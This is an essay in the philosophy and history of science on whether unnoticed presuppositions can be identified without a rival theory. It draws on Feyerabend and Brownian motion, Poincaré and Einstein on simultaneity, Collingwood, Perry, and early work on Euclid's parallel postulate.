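Feyerabend concludes that "prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis". But the steps of his argument concern testing an assumption rather than finding one. In his table example, he finds three assumptions by thinking about how people talk. He could reply that by the time he wrote, scientists had long since worked out other accounts of vision, so he already had the contrast. Even so, he says only that we are "usually" unaware of such assumptions. In a footnote he also credits Aristotle with reaching, by careful analysis of continuous motion, ideas that modern physicists reached only through experiment. One of them is that a moving object has no precise length.

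Feyerabend also asks much less of a rival than the strict claim does. He accepts alternatives from ancient myths, discarded science and "the fantasies of cranks". In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), he credits Karl Popper with the point that scientists need not even state the alternative explicitly, since it can be part of their background knowledge. If such sources can provide the contrast, an inquirer can start inventing contrasts before anyone has a serious rival theory, so Feyerabend's argument is less discouraging for an audit than it first appears.

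Because the possible rival theories are endless, deciding which to invent is difficult. Aguilar Sandoval (2025), in *Feyerabend on Mach and Einstein*, points out that Feyerabend objected when Einstein called the principles of physics "free creations" of the mind. On this reading, Feyerabend wanted the context of a problem to limit which theories were worth inventing.

### Brownian motion and the second law

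Feyerabend's main example comes from the physics of heat. In the summer of 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through his microscope that tiny particles from pollen grains kept moving in water. He first suspected that the movement had something to do with life. But Coko recounts in *Controlling the Invisible* that Brown then found it in particles from plants that had been dead for a century, from window glass, and from a fragment of the Sphinx.

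The movement is puzzling because of the second law of thermodynamics. In its nineteenth-century form, the law rules out any device that keeps turning the heat of its surroundings into work without a temperature difference to drive it. Physicists call such a device a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. A ship fitted with one could cross the ocean using only heat drawn from the seawater. A Brownian particle seems to be a tiny example. Drag from the water should stop it almost at once, yet it never stops. If nothing outside is pushing it, its energy must come from the heat of the water.

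According to the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and the particle moves because water molecules strike it unevenly from different sides. The second law is therefore true only on average, and the average is extremely reliable for a bucket of water but not for a speck. In classical thermodynamics, heat and temperature were properties of matter in bulk, and the second law was exact. Some of its supporters, known as energeticists, did not believe in atoms.

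Feyerabend asks whether physicists could have discovered that Brownian motion refutes the classical second law if they had never had the kinetic theory. He does not know whether they would have realised that the motion was relevant, though he guesses that they would have dismissed it as an oddity. But he is sure that they could not have shown that it refutes the law. They would have had to measure the particle's exact motion to work out its changing energy and the energy it loses to the water's resistance. They would also have had to measure the heat leaving the water precisely enough to show that the two amounts balance, and neither measurement is possible. In the 1962 paper, Feyerabend adds that they could only have waited for a rare, large fluctuation, which they could not have repeated and everyone would have distrusted.

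Einstein found a way round these measurements in 1905. Using the kinetic theory, he calculated how far a particle should drift on average. For a sphere of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η at absolute temperature T, the mean square of its displacement along one direction after time t is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant and N is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, so a particle takes four times as long to drift twice as far. Einstein calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. An experimenter could check this with a microscope and a clock, without following the particle's whole path or measuring any heat. Jean Perrin did so between 1908 and 1911, and the results agreed with Einstein's predictions.

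Without Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, experimenters had been measuring the wrong thing. In 1900, F. M. Exner reported that Brownian particles moved far too slowly for molecular impacts to be the cause. Einstein explained, in a passage Feyerabend quotes, that no observer can follow a particle's actual path over a very short time. Its apparent speed is an average over many changes of direction and corresponds to no real property of the motion. So before 1905, published evidence counted against the molecular explanation, which turned out to be right.

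### Did Gouy do it without a rival?

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argues that Feyerabend has the history wrong. The real difficulty, he says, was to justify a correct and relevant description of the motion, and physicists neither needed a rival theory for this nor thought they did. He relies on experiments by the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy, who from 1888 examined possible outside influences one by one and found that none of them affected the motion. Gouy concluded that the motion goes on in a closed system and therefore contradicts the second law. Laymon allows that a successful rival theory can strengthen the case for such a description but denies that one is necessary.

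In *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988), S. G. Couvalis defended Feyerabend by arguing that nobody had refuted the second law before physicists confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and that nobody could have done so without confirming the remarkable predictions of some rival. Gouy could exclude only the causes he had thought of, and an unknown source of energy might have been driving the particles. This was a reasonable worry in 1888, since physicists did not discover X-rays until 1895. Stanford makes the same objection as Couvalis, but to eliminative inference in general.

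Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, add that Gouy was a fervent atomist who used models like those of the kinetic theorist James Clerk Maxwell. They think the sixty years between Brown's observations and Gouy's conclusion were no coincidence, because nobody had the kinetic theory of gases for most of that time. Gouy did not persuade the energeticists. Even after his experiments, the most widely accepted explanation was that small currents in the liquid moved the particles, which would not contradict the second law. In 1904 the mathematician Henri Poincaré described Gouy's results in a lecture and said that nothing yet proved that the classical principles would fail.

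Gouy's atomism seems a weaker point than Couvalis's unknown source of energy. It helps explain why Gouy ran his experiments and trusted the result, but someone who rejected atoms could still have asked whether the evidence was good. It is more telling that physicists who accepted the conflict could draw opposite conclusions from it. In September 1906, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *Brownian Motion*, Wilhelm Röntgen asked Einstein about an objection he attributed to Gouy, that explaining the motion by molecular impacts is hard to reconcile with the second law. Röntgen raised this as a difficulty for the molecular explanation rather than for the law.

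Coko's account of the nineteenth-century experiments falls between the two sides. Investigators spent decades carefully ruling out causes of the particles' motion. The French botanist Adolphe Brongniart, for example, sealed his samples under a thin film of mica to stop evaporation, and the particles kept moving. Such work never established the cause, but it made the existing explanations look inadequate, which strengthened the case for the explanation kinetic theorists already had. Coko argues that neither exclusion nor the molecular hypothesis could have settled the question alone.

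This dispute is about when physicists could show that a presupposition, that the second law holds exactly at every scale, was false. It does not support the strict claim that they could not have recognised the presupposition at all without a rival. The kinetic theory was also not an unconceived alternative by 1888. Feyerabend's case fits the ranking claim better, because physicists could suspect the second law for years without being able to tell whether to reject the law or the molecular hypothesis. One episode can't establish his claim that the case is "typical" of the relation between general theories and facts.

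### Collingwood's historical method

The English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood agreed that people are mostly unaware of their deepest assumptions, but he thought an investigator could uncover them. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he starts from the idea that every statement answers a question and every question presupposes something. If someone asks what caused a fever, she presupposes that it had a cause. He calls a presupposition relative if it is itself the answer to an earlier question, as most are, and absolute if it answers no question. He thought absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, because only an answer to a question can be true or false.

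One way to find hidden presuppositions is to keep asking for reasons. Collingwood imagines questioning a pathologist about the cause of some event in a disease. The pathologist can explain how researchers discovered the cause. When he is asked how he knew there was a cause to discover, he replies that everything that happens has one. When he is asked how he knows that, he loses his temper. Collingwood takes his anger as a sign that the questioner has reached an absolute presupposition.

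His main method, however, was historical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* describes him as wanting to change metaphysics from a study of being into a study of the absolute presuppositions that govern different forms of inquiry. According to Corfield's summary of *An Essay on Metaphysics*, one of the book's three case studies concerns causation. Collingwood claims that Newton's followers presupposed that some events have causes, that Kant presupposed that all of them do, and that the physicists of his own day presupposed that none do. A historian who compares these positions can see that each relies on an assumption, even if the people who held it never stated it.

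This may not avoid Feyerabend's argument, since the historian also works by contrasting theories. But those theories can be old and discarded, so an inquirer doesn't have to wait for the theory that will eventually replace her own. The questioning method doesn't seem to need a rival theory at all.

If Collingwood is right, the strict claim is false. But his methods help little with the ranking claim. He holds that it makes no sense to ask whether an absolute presupposition is true, so his investigator ends up with a list of presuppositions and no reason to doubt one more than another. His view also fits poorly with the case of "at the same time", where it is natural to say that physicists had presupposed something false.

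Collingwood offers one test that could help, which is to ask whether people can hold a set of presuppositions together. He called presuppositions that pass this test "consupponible". *Collingwood and Logical Positivism* describes how he used the test against the logical positivists, who held that every meaningful statement about the world must be checkable by experience. He argued that this principle conflicted with another of their central claims. An inquirer who finds such a conflict knows that she must give up something on her list of presuppositions, but she doesn't know which item.

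### Talking about the weather in one place

Feyerabend's argument concerns assumptions that people use in every observation. A presupposition can also stay hidden because the condition it depends on never changes. John Perry, an American philosopher of language, described a simple case in "Thought without Representation" (1986). His son looks out of the window and says "It is raining". Rain can fall in one town and not in the next, so whether the statement is true depends on the place it is about. Perry calls the place an unarticulated constituent, meaning something that the truth of the statement depends on but that no part of the sentence stands for.

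Perry's son could have named the place if anyone had asked. But Perry also imagines a small group of people in what he calls Z-land, who never travel or hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for where they live. When one of them says "It is raining", the others close their windows and cancel their picnics. We would say that it rains at a time and in a place, but their weather talk works with only the time, because the place is always the same.

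Careful study of their language may not help them. Even for English, philosophers disagree about whether the sentence contains a hidden variable for the place. Jason Stanley argued in 2000 that it does. His evidence includes sentences such as "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains", which can mean that it rains wherever John is. If he is right, English speakers can find the missing place by studying their own grammar. The people of Z-land could use the same sentence about John, but he is always in Z-land, so nothing they say ever requires the extra variable.

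The general form is as follows. People treat a relation as holding between a and b, but it really holds between a, b and some further thing p:

- accepted theory: R(a, b)
- rival theory: R*(a, b, p)

Suppose that p has had the same value, p₀, in every observation so far, and that at p₀ the two theories agree about every a and b. Each theory then gives the observations exactly the same probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing one's confidence in the light of evidence, can be written as

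P(rival | data) / P(accepted | data) = [P(data | rival) / P(data | accepted)] × [P(rival) / P(accepted)]

The fraction in the first square brackets equals 1, so seeing the data does not change the odds. Someone who initially thinks the accepted theory is ten times as likely, perhaps because it is simpler, will still think so after a million observations at p₀. The phrase "at the same time" has this form, with the frame of reference as p.

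The same thing can happen when p does vary, if its effects are too small to measure. *Against Method* mentions Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, the rate depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth, so Galileo's law was missing a place for height. But the rate differs by only about three parts in 100,000 between the top and bottom of a 100-metre tower, which nobody in the seventeenth century could have detected with a falling stone. This case and Z-land are both examples of what Sklar calls transient underdetermination.

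However, the argument applies only to data collected while p stays the same. Someone who walks out of Z-land on a wet day and finds a dry valley has evidence that separates the two theories, and she needs no theory of weather to get it. Inquirers can vary a condition they have never named just by working in unfamiliar circumstances. Even without leaving, they may notice signs of a missing place. If Z-land were a long valley, people at opposite ends would sometimes disagree about whether it was raining, though none had made a mistake. Persistent disagreement between competent users of a concept is therefore worth investigating.

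We also risk finding missing places everywhere, because anyone can add a place to any relation. For all we have observed, whether one person is taller than another might depend on something that has never varied in human history. Nearly all such suggestions are idle, and their form doesn't help us pick out the few that aren't.

### Four reasons why an alternative stays out of reach

If the data don't force a rival theory on anyone, people have to come up with it in some other way. They can fail to do so for at least four reasons, and an audit that helps with one may be useless against another.

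Sometimes people cannot express the alternative in the concepts they have. Sirtes and Oberheim give the example of a single molecule in a container. It can have a temperature in statistical thermodynamics, but in classical thermodynamics the idea makes no sense. A physicist who rechecked every statement of the classical theory would not have found this idea, because all those statements used the same vocabulary. A better audit would collect questions that competent speakers reject as meaningless, such as "How hot is one molecule?", and ask what they are assuming when they reject them. It could also borrow concepts from other fields. Lacking the right concepts is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome, but it is not always absolute, since the question about the molecule is grammatical and uses familiar words.

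In other cases people have the concepts but never find the alternative when they search. In 1829 the French physiologist François Raspail published a list of possible causes of Brownian motion, including evaporation, electricity, the vibrations of large towns, and movements of the observer's hands. According to Coko, this remained the essential list for most of the century. Molecular motion was not on it, and Brownian motion played no part in the early development of the kinetic theory, although by then physicists had all the words they needed to connect the two. A more systematic search could help, for example by going through the causes known in other fields for each unexplained phenomenon, however unlikely the combination.

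An alternative may also be available but dismissed as absurd. Some ancient Greeks held that the Earth moves, and Ptolemy called the idea "entirely ridiculous". He argued, among other things, that clouds and thrown objects would be left behind as the Earth turned. This assumes that things in the air do not share the Earth's motion, which is part of the physics that a defender of a moving Earth would reject. An audit could record which ideas experts have dismissed and why, then check whether their reasons depend on the theory in question. The search is much easier in such cases because someone has already thought of the alternative.

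Finally, people may discuss an alternative but decide that it can't be tested. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading energeticist, accused the atomists of inventing pseudo-problems because he thought no experiment could show that their hypotheses had any real content. He changed his mind after Perrin's experiments. Feyerabend took the example of Brownian motion from the physicist David Bohm, who used it to defend his own "hidden variables", unobserved processes that he thought might underlie quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, Bohm replied to critics who called them untestable that atoms had been in the same position until Einstein found a test.

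That reply shows only that we can be wrong to call an idea untestable, and many ideas that look untestable probably are. Auditors can at least record what observation would settle the question and why people think it can't be made, then revisit that judgment from time to time. They should not wait only for better instruments, because new theoretical work can also make an idea testable. People had been watching Brownian particles for almost eighty years before Einstein calculated what they should measure.

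## Absolute simultaneity: what was noticed before 1905 and what was not

People had written about simultaneity long before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and some of them came close to identifying the assumption he gave up. This casts doubt on the strict claim that nobody could have recognised the presupposition behind "at the same time" until a rival theory, in this case special relativity, denied it.

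### Newton's open assumption

In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton explicitly distinguished absolute time, which passes evenly whatever else happens, from the measures of it that people take from clocks. Matias Slavov, in *Time as an Empirical Concept in Special Relativity*, traces this distinction to Newton's laws of motion. A body with no force on it covers equal distances in equal times, and Newton wanted "equal times" to mean something that did not depend on any particular clock. On Newton's view, two events are simultaneous if the time between them is zero, whoever observes them.

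Philosophers argued about this doctrine for two centuries. Immanuel Kant held that we can't get the idea of time from experience, because we already need it to perceive things as simultaneous or successive. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach called absolute time "an idle metaphysical conception", because nobody could measure it against any motion.

So Newton's followers could read both their assumption about time and attacks on it in print. But the doctrine combined several claims. One, which Mach attacked, was that time would pass even if nothing changed. Another was that all observers, however they move, must agree on which distant events are simultaneous. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, finds no examination of this second claim in Mach or in David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whom Einstein also credited. A critic can therefore reject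 a whole doctrine without examining the part that later causes problems.

### How two observers come to disagree

Einstein based special relativity on two postulates. The principle of relativity is that the laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant speed in a straight line. The light postulate is that light in empty space travels at the same speed c, about 300,000 kilometres per second, however its source is moving. Together they imply that someone who chases a beam of light at half its speed will still measure its speed as c, which seems impossible.

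Norton's *Discovering the Relativity of Simultaneity* gives a simplified version of Einstein's solution. Clocks A and B stand at opposite ends of a platform, and each flashes when it reads zero. An observer at the midpoint receives both flashes together. The light from each end travelled the same distance at the same speed, so she concludes that the flashes were simultaneous.

A second observer sees the whole platform moving at speed v in the direction from A to B. He agrees that the two flashes reach the midpoint together. But for him the midpoint was moving away from the light that left A and towards the light that left B. If the platform has length L by his measurements, the journeys took these times:

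- from A: (L/2) / (c − v)
- from B: (L/2) / (c + v)

The light from A took longer but arrived at the same moment, so it must have left earlier. Subtracting one time from the other shows how much earlier:

vL / (c² − v²)

L is slightly less than Δx, the length that the first observer measures. To measure a moving platform, an observer has to mark the positions of both ends at the same time, so people who disagree about simultaneity also disagree about length. In this case L = Δx/γ, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Substituting this gives the standard formula for the offset:

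Δt = γvΔx / c²

Neither observer has made a mistake, and both have applied the same rule for deciding when two flashes are simultaneous.

The result depends on how light behaves. Suppose light were like a bullet, so that the speed of the platform was added to the speed of the light it emitted. For the second observer, the light from A would travel at c + v and the light from B at c − v. Relative to the midpoint, each would move at exactly c, so both journeys would take the same time and he would agree that the flashes were simultaneous. Careful thought about clocks and signals is therefore not enough to show that simultaneity is relative, because a physicist who thought just as carefully but believed the bullet theory would have confirmed Newton's view.

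At ordinary speeds the offset is tiny. The Earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres per second. For two clocks 6,000 kilometres apart along the direction of this motion, the formula gives an offset of about 2 microseconds between the judgments of someone on the Earth and someone at rest relative to the sun.

Nineteenth-century astronomers compared distant clocks by telegraph, but the relativity of simultaneity was too small an effect for them to notice. Poincaré wrote in 1898 that when they compared clocks in Paris and Berlin, they usually ignored the signal's travel time because the correction was well within their errors of observation. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to travel that far. The relativistic offset between two clocks is only v/c of the time light takes to pass between them, which is one part in ten thousand for the Earth's motion. Better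 clocks alone wouldn't have revealed it, because every clock in the telegraph network shared the Earth's motion. The frame of reference never varied, like the place in Z-land.

### Poincaré's question

Poincaré made his remark about the telegraph in *The Measure of Time*, an essay about what people mean when they say that two distant events happened at the same time. He starts by observing that each of us knows directly the order of our own experiences. But we also want to fit other people's experiences into that order, along with physical events that nobody experiences. To do this, we need to know what makes two stretches of time equal, and what makes two events in different places simultaneous. He says the first problem was already familiar, while the second had attracted much less attention.

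His treatment of the first shows how he looks for assumptions. Astronomers used the rotation of the Earth as their standard clock, but many of them believed that the tides were slowing it down. If a day is the unit of time by definition, it makes no sense to say that days are getting longer. Poincaré therefore asks what the astronomers must be assuming for their statement to make sense. He finds the answer in their proofs, which relied on Newton's law of gravitation and the conservation of energy. Without saying so, they were defining time in whatever way kept those laws true and the equations of mechanics simple.

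Poincaré then turns to distant events. In 1572 Tycho Brahe saw a new star whose light had taken at least two hundred years to reach the Earth, so we say that the star flared up before Columbus reached America. He argues that this statement has no meaning by itself and gets one only from a convention.

An unlimited intelligence that perceived everything and put it all in order, as we do with the little we see, couldn't tell us which events are simultaneous, because we have no access to such a mind. Poincaré suspects that everyone, atheists included, unconsciously imagines something like it. It is also circular to define time order by causation, for example by saying that I wrote a letter before my friend read it because my writing it caused him to read it. We often decide which of two events was the cause by finding out which came first.

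A third example is the sun, Jupiter and Saturn, which he treats as if nothing else existed. From the planets' positions and velocities at one instant, we can calculate where they will be at any other. We can also do the calculation from Jupiter's position at one instant and Saturn's at a different one, using laws that are more complicated but just as exact. Only convenience keeps us from calling those two instants simultaneous.

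Finally, Poincaré looks at what scientists do in practice. An astronomer who says that an event on a star happened fifty years ago relies on a value for the speed of light. To measure that speed, he first had to assume that light travels equally fast in all directions. Poincaré points out that no experiment could verify this assumption directly, though measurements might have contradicted it by disagreeing with one another. A navigator finding his longitude has to work out the time in Paris. He can carry a clock set to Paris time, observe an eclipse of the moon or use the telegraph, and each method uses a different rule about simultaneity.

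Poincaré concludes that we have no direct intuition of simultaneity. We rely on many small rules, which we apply "almost always without taking count of them" and choose because they keep the laws of nature simple. He calls this "unconscious opportunism".

The essay comes close to being an audit of one concept. Mostly by examining what people said and how they worked, Poincaré found something they relied on without noticing when they used the phrase "at the same time", stated it, and argued that the facts did not force it on them. But he never considers two observers who disagree because one is moving relative to the other. A rule can be conventional and still be the same for everyone, as the starting date of the year could be if all countries used one calendar. *Hypothesis and convention in Poincaré's defense of Galilei spacetime* (Walter, 2009) therefore treats the conventionality of simultaneity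 in classical mechanics, which Poincaré was the first to discuss, as a different problem from the one that arises in relativity.

### Local time

Two years later Poincaré had moving clocks to think about as well. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz believed in the ether and wanted to explain why experiments kept failing to detect the Earth's motion through it. In 1895 he showed that Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light predict no detectable effect proportional to v/c. His proof replaced the ordinary time t with what he called "local time":

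t′ = t − vx/c²

Lorentz treated local time as a mathematical device. In 1900 Poincaré gave it a physical meaning, which Walter (2014) describes in *Poincaré on clocks in motion*. Suppose two people with clocks are moving together through the ether, a distance x apart. They set their clocks by exchanging light signals, and assume that the signals take equally long in each direction. According to the ether theory they are wrong, because the signal takes x/(c − v) one way and x/(c + v) the other. Their clocks will therefore be out of step by half the difference, which is very nearly vx/c², and so will show local time.

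This is almost the same calculation as the one for the platform. Poincaré even worked out the effect for clocks on the Earth: a third of a nanosecond per kilometre, or 2 microseconds over 6,000 kilometres. Unlike Einstein, he thought that clocks at rest in the ether show true time, and that moving clocks set by light signals are slightly wrong in a way their users can't detect.

Poincaré continued to distinguish true time from apparent time. In a lecture in St Louis in 1904 he considered signals faster than light, which would show that the clocks were out of step and therefore moving. He had some reason to take such signals seriously, since Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that gravity acts a million times faster than light. In 1905 Poincaré put Lorentz's equations into their modern form, but in 1906–07 he was still teaching students in Paris that nobody could truly synchronize moving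 clocks. By 1912 he knew that physicists were adopting a new account of space and time. He told an audience in London that these physicists were choosing a new convention because they found it more convenient, and that anyone who preferred the old one could legitimately keep it.

Walter reports that historians have reached no consensus on what Poincaré thought the equations meant, partly because the surviving texts are inconsistent at crucial points. Norton, in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, suggests that Poincaré saw the light-signal procedure as another illustration that clock-setting is conventional rather than as a discovery about time. He also warns against judging Poincaré only by how close he came to Einstein. A physicist could coherently accept that no experiment would ever reveal the ether and still believe in it.

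### Seven years of electrodynamics

According to Norton's reconstruction, Einstein worked for seven years or more on the physics of moving magnets, charges and light, and began to question simultaneity only in the last five or six weeks of that work.

Einstein started with a magnet and a wire. According to Maxwell's theory, a magnet at rest in the ether has only a magnetic field, while a magnet moving through the ether has an electric field as well. If a wire travels along with the moving magnet, the electric field would drive a current through it in one direction, and the wire's motion through the magnetic field would drive an equal current in the other. The two effects cancel, so there is no current to reveal the motion. Einstein found it unbearable that the theory described two different situations when nobody could observe a difference. He concluded that whether there is an electric field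 around a magnet depends on the motion of the observer.

This idea was right but did not solve the problem. Norton shows that, with the ordinary notions of space and time, one rule for converting fields between observers makes two of Maxwell's four equations obey the principle of relativity, but the other two need a different rule. Einstein then tried to replace Maxwell's theory with an emission theory of light, in which light behaves like the bullets described earlier. That also failed because, as far as anyone knew, intensity, colour and polarisation fully described a light wave, so nothing in the wave could indicate how fast its source had been moving.

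By 1905 Einstein had two principles he could neither give up nor reconcile. In a lecture in Kyoto in 1922, he recalled taking the problem to his friend Michele Besso in Bern. They discussed it at length, and the next day he told Besso he had solved it. The solution concerned the concept of time, and he finished the theory about five weeks later.

Norton conjectures that Einstein discovered the relativity of simultaneity by thinking about stellar aberration. People usually assume that he started from clocks and light signals, because his 1905 paper presents it that way, but none of his recollections confirm this. Astronomers had known since the 1720s that they must tilt their telescopes slightly, by up to about twenty seconds of arc, to allow for the Earth's motion. Einstein said that this effect, stellar aberration, had influenced him. If the principle of relativity holds, a flat wave of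 starlight that is level for someone at rest relative to the star must be slightly tilted for someone on the Earth. A wave is level if both of its ends cross a horizontal line at the same time, so observers who disagree about the tilt also disagree about simultaneity. Lorentz's local time gives the correct size of this disagreement.

Norton presents this as a possibility that fits fragmentary evidence. If he is right, astronomers had for almost 180 years been able to see through their telescopes an effect far too small to detect by telegraph. They had no reason to interpret it as a fact about time, because they could explain it by the telescope's motion.

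It is also unclear how much Poincaré influenced Einstein. The editors of Einstein's papers say in their notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* that his procedure for setting clocks closely resembles the one Poincaré published in 1900. Einstein cited that article in 1906, but the editors have found no evidence of when he first read it. They add that an editorial note in the German translation of one of Poincaré's books included a passage from the 1898 essay. Einstein later named Poincaré among the authors who had influenced him, but in describing how he discovered special relativity, the philosophers he thanked were Hume and Mach.

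### A test for concepts

Norton argues that Einstein got a general test for concepts from Hume and Mach. Under this test, a concept can represent something real only insofar as it is grounded in experience. Hume applied it by asking which sense impression an idea came from. Einstein's version appears in an interview that the psychologist Max Wertheimer conducted in 1916 and probably reconstructed from notes. In that version, the word "hunchback" has a clear meaning only if there is some way to find out whether a man has a hunched back, and "simultaneous" likewise means something to a physicist only if he can decide whether it applies in an actual case.

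People can directly observe that two events in the same place are simultaneous. Anyone on the platform can see the train arrive as the hand of a watch reaches seven. They can't do this for distant events, because nobody experiences both directly. Einstein later explained that people had overlooked this because light reaches us so quickly in everyday life that we fail to distinguish between seeing two things at once and their happening at once.

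Mach would have rejected a concept that failed the test. Hume was more tolerant, and thought we can keep using the idea of causation if we recognise that it comes from habit. Einstein went further, and took the failure to mean he was free to define the concept himself. He stipulated, in effect, that two flashes are simultaneous if their light meets at the midpoint between them. The definition does not assume that observers in relative motion will agree, so the behaviour of light can settle whether they do. Norton thinks this freedom may be why Einstein said he owed more to Hume than to Mach. Einstein told Besso in 1917 that Mach's approach could not give birth to anything living and could only "stamp out harmful vermin".

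Philosophers disagree about how strictly Einstein meant the test. William Lane Craig reads him as a verificationist, someone who holds that a statement is meaningless if nobody could check it. Slavov rejects this reading because Einstein distinguished events from observations of them, and took events to be real whether or not anyone was watching.

Strictly applied, the test would have been a poor guide to which concepts would fail, because it cast doubt on ideas that physicists were right to keep as well as on absolute simultaneity. Hume concluded from it that an unchanging object cannot be said to last for any length of time. Einstein ignored this, and in 1917 he proposed a model of the universe in which nothing changes on the large scale. He also thought that Mach's principles, if followed through, would have required rejecting atoms, which turned out to exist, and even physical reality.

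### How far to trust Einstein's recollection

In 1946, four decades after the event, Einstein wrote that recognising the axiom and its arbitrary character already amounted to the essentials of the solution. This seems to support the idea that analysis can be enough. However, two earlier recollections, the Kyoto lecture of 1922 and a voice recording from 1924, both describe a long period of failure followed by a sudden solution. The lecture survives only in a listener's Japanese notes, and the quality of the translations is uncertain.

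In his 1916 obituary of Mach, Einstein wrote that Mach might well have discovered relativity if physicists had been worrying about the constancy of the speed of light when he was young. Without that stimulus, even Mach, with his critical instincts, did not feel the need to define distant simultaneity. Einstein was being generous to a man who had just died, but he had no obvious reason to invent the condition about the speed of light.

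Poincaré's case is a better test of Einstein's 1946 remark. Poincaré recognised the arbitrary character of distant simultaneity in 1898, but this did not give him the solution. The same recognition was nearly enough for Einstein in the spring of 1905 because he already had the two postulates and knew that they seemed to conflict. His remark is probably accurate about his own situation, but misleading as general advice.

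### The strict claim and the 1898 essay

Two presuppositions were at work in the ordinary use of "at the same time":

- Whether distant events are simultaneous is a plain fact, which does not depend on our adopting any rule.
- Observers in relative motion will agree about which distant events are simultaneous.

Poincaré stated and questioned the assumption of absolute simultaneity in 1898, before anyone had worked out a theory that denied it. This one case refutes the strict claim that no presupposition can be identified until such a theory exists.

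A defender might answer that Poincaré did have something to contrast with Newton's view. Lorentz's local time, published three years earlier, was not a rival on this point because Lorentz kept true time as well. Non-Euclidean geometry is a better candidate. Mathematicians had developed it decades before, and in 1891 Poincaré had argued that the axioms of geometry are conventions. He may well have learned to ask his question about time by first asking it about space. That would support Feyerabend's view that people find their assumptions by contrast. It would not support the strict claim, which requires a rival to the theory in question, because the contrast came from another subject.

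The defender could also retreat and apply the strict claim only to presuppositions that later fail. The second presupposition is the one that special relativity denies, and Poincaré's essay doesn't mention it. His interpretation of local time in 1900 came very close, because he described moving observers whose clocks would disagree with clocks at rest. But he took this to be a fault in the clocks, and went on assuming that there was a true answer about which events were simultaneous. So this narrower claim survives Poincaré's work. (Philosophers still argue about whether the first presupposition failed at all, since even in relativity it may or may not be a convention which events are simultaneous for a single observer.)

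Einstein's own recognition is harder to classify. He recognized the presupposition about five weeks before he had a complete theory, so strictly speaking he too identified it without a finished rival. But he already had both postulates, the idea that fields depend on the observer, and Lorentz's equation for local time. He lacked a way to make them consistent, and giving up absolute simultaneity provided it. He therefore recognized the presupposition in the course of making the new theory, rather than by first examining the concept of time and then looking for a theory to fit.

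The episode gives the ranking claim more support. Poincaré listed the rules behind simultaneity but had no reason to expect trouble from them, and recommended keeping them because they were convenient. Einstein knew for years that something in his assumptions was wrong. He first blamed Maxwell's theory, which turned out to need no change, and turned to time only when he had run out of other ideas. Even after 1905 the evidence did not compel anyone to give up absolute simultaneity. Craig still defends it, along with a privileged frame of reference that no experiment can detect, and his version uses the same equations as Einstein's. Most physicists reject such a frame because they see no use for it, though no measurement has ruled it out.

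Someone could have asked Poincaré's question much earlier. Ole Rømer showed in 1676, eleven years before the *Principia*, that light takes time to travel, and an astronomer then could have wondered what it means to say that something is happening on Jupiter now. But he would have had no evidence that the speed of light is independent of the motion of its source. Without that evidence, as the bullet theory shows, an equally careful analysis could have led him back to absolute simultaneity.

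## Presuppositions found without a finished rival

Poincaré's essay refutes the strict claim, but one case isn't enough to tell us how often analysis works, or whether it can pick out the assumptions that will fail. There are three more cases, from geometry, quantum mechanics and particle physics. In each, someone singled out an assumption, and gave reasons for doing so, before anyone had established a theory that denies it.

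### Euclid's fifth postulate

Euclid built his geometry on a short list of statements that he did not prove. Under the fifth postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, those two lines will eventually meet on that side.

Unlike the others, this postulate is long and depends on what happens when lines are extended without limit. Euclid avoided using it until his 29th proposition, and he proved its converse as a theorem. In the fifth century the philosopher Proclus wrote that it should be "struck from the postulates altogether", because it was a theorem that needed a proof. He pointed out that some curves approach each other for ever without touching. Until someone proved that straight lines cannot do this, he thought, it was only plausible that they would meet. Papadopoulos and Théret (2026), in *Johann Heinrich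 Lambert's memoir "Theorie der Parallellinien"*, quote this passage and mention an 1888 article that listed 134 attempts at a proof.

In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Giovanni Saccheri tried to prove the postulate by denying it and looking for a contradiction. He drew a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to its base. The two upper angles must be equal, and if they are right angles, the fifth postulate follows. Saccheri correctly ruled out obtuse angles, because they conflict with Euclid's assumption that a line can be extended indefinitely. From the remaining case, acute angles, he deduced strange results, including straight lines that come ever closer together without meeting, as Proclus had feared. He eventually claimed to have found a contradiction, but his argument fails, and *A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870* (2014) calls it obscure.

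The Swiss mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert tried again in 1766. He was more cautious, and *Notes on Bolyai's 'Appendix'* (2023) quotes his warning that people can develop such proofs until apparently only "a mere trifle remains". Lambert showed that if the angles are acute, the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and larger triangles fall further short. Two figures could not have the same shape and different sizes, so geometry would supply a unit of length. Lambert wrote that this almost made one wish the hypothesis were true. He also noticed that the formulas resembled those for triangles on a sphere, and suggested that the hypothesis might hold on an "imaginary sphere". He admitted that most of his attempts to find a contradiction had failed, and he never published the work.

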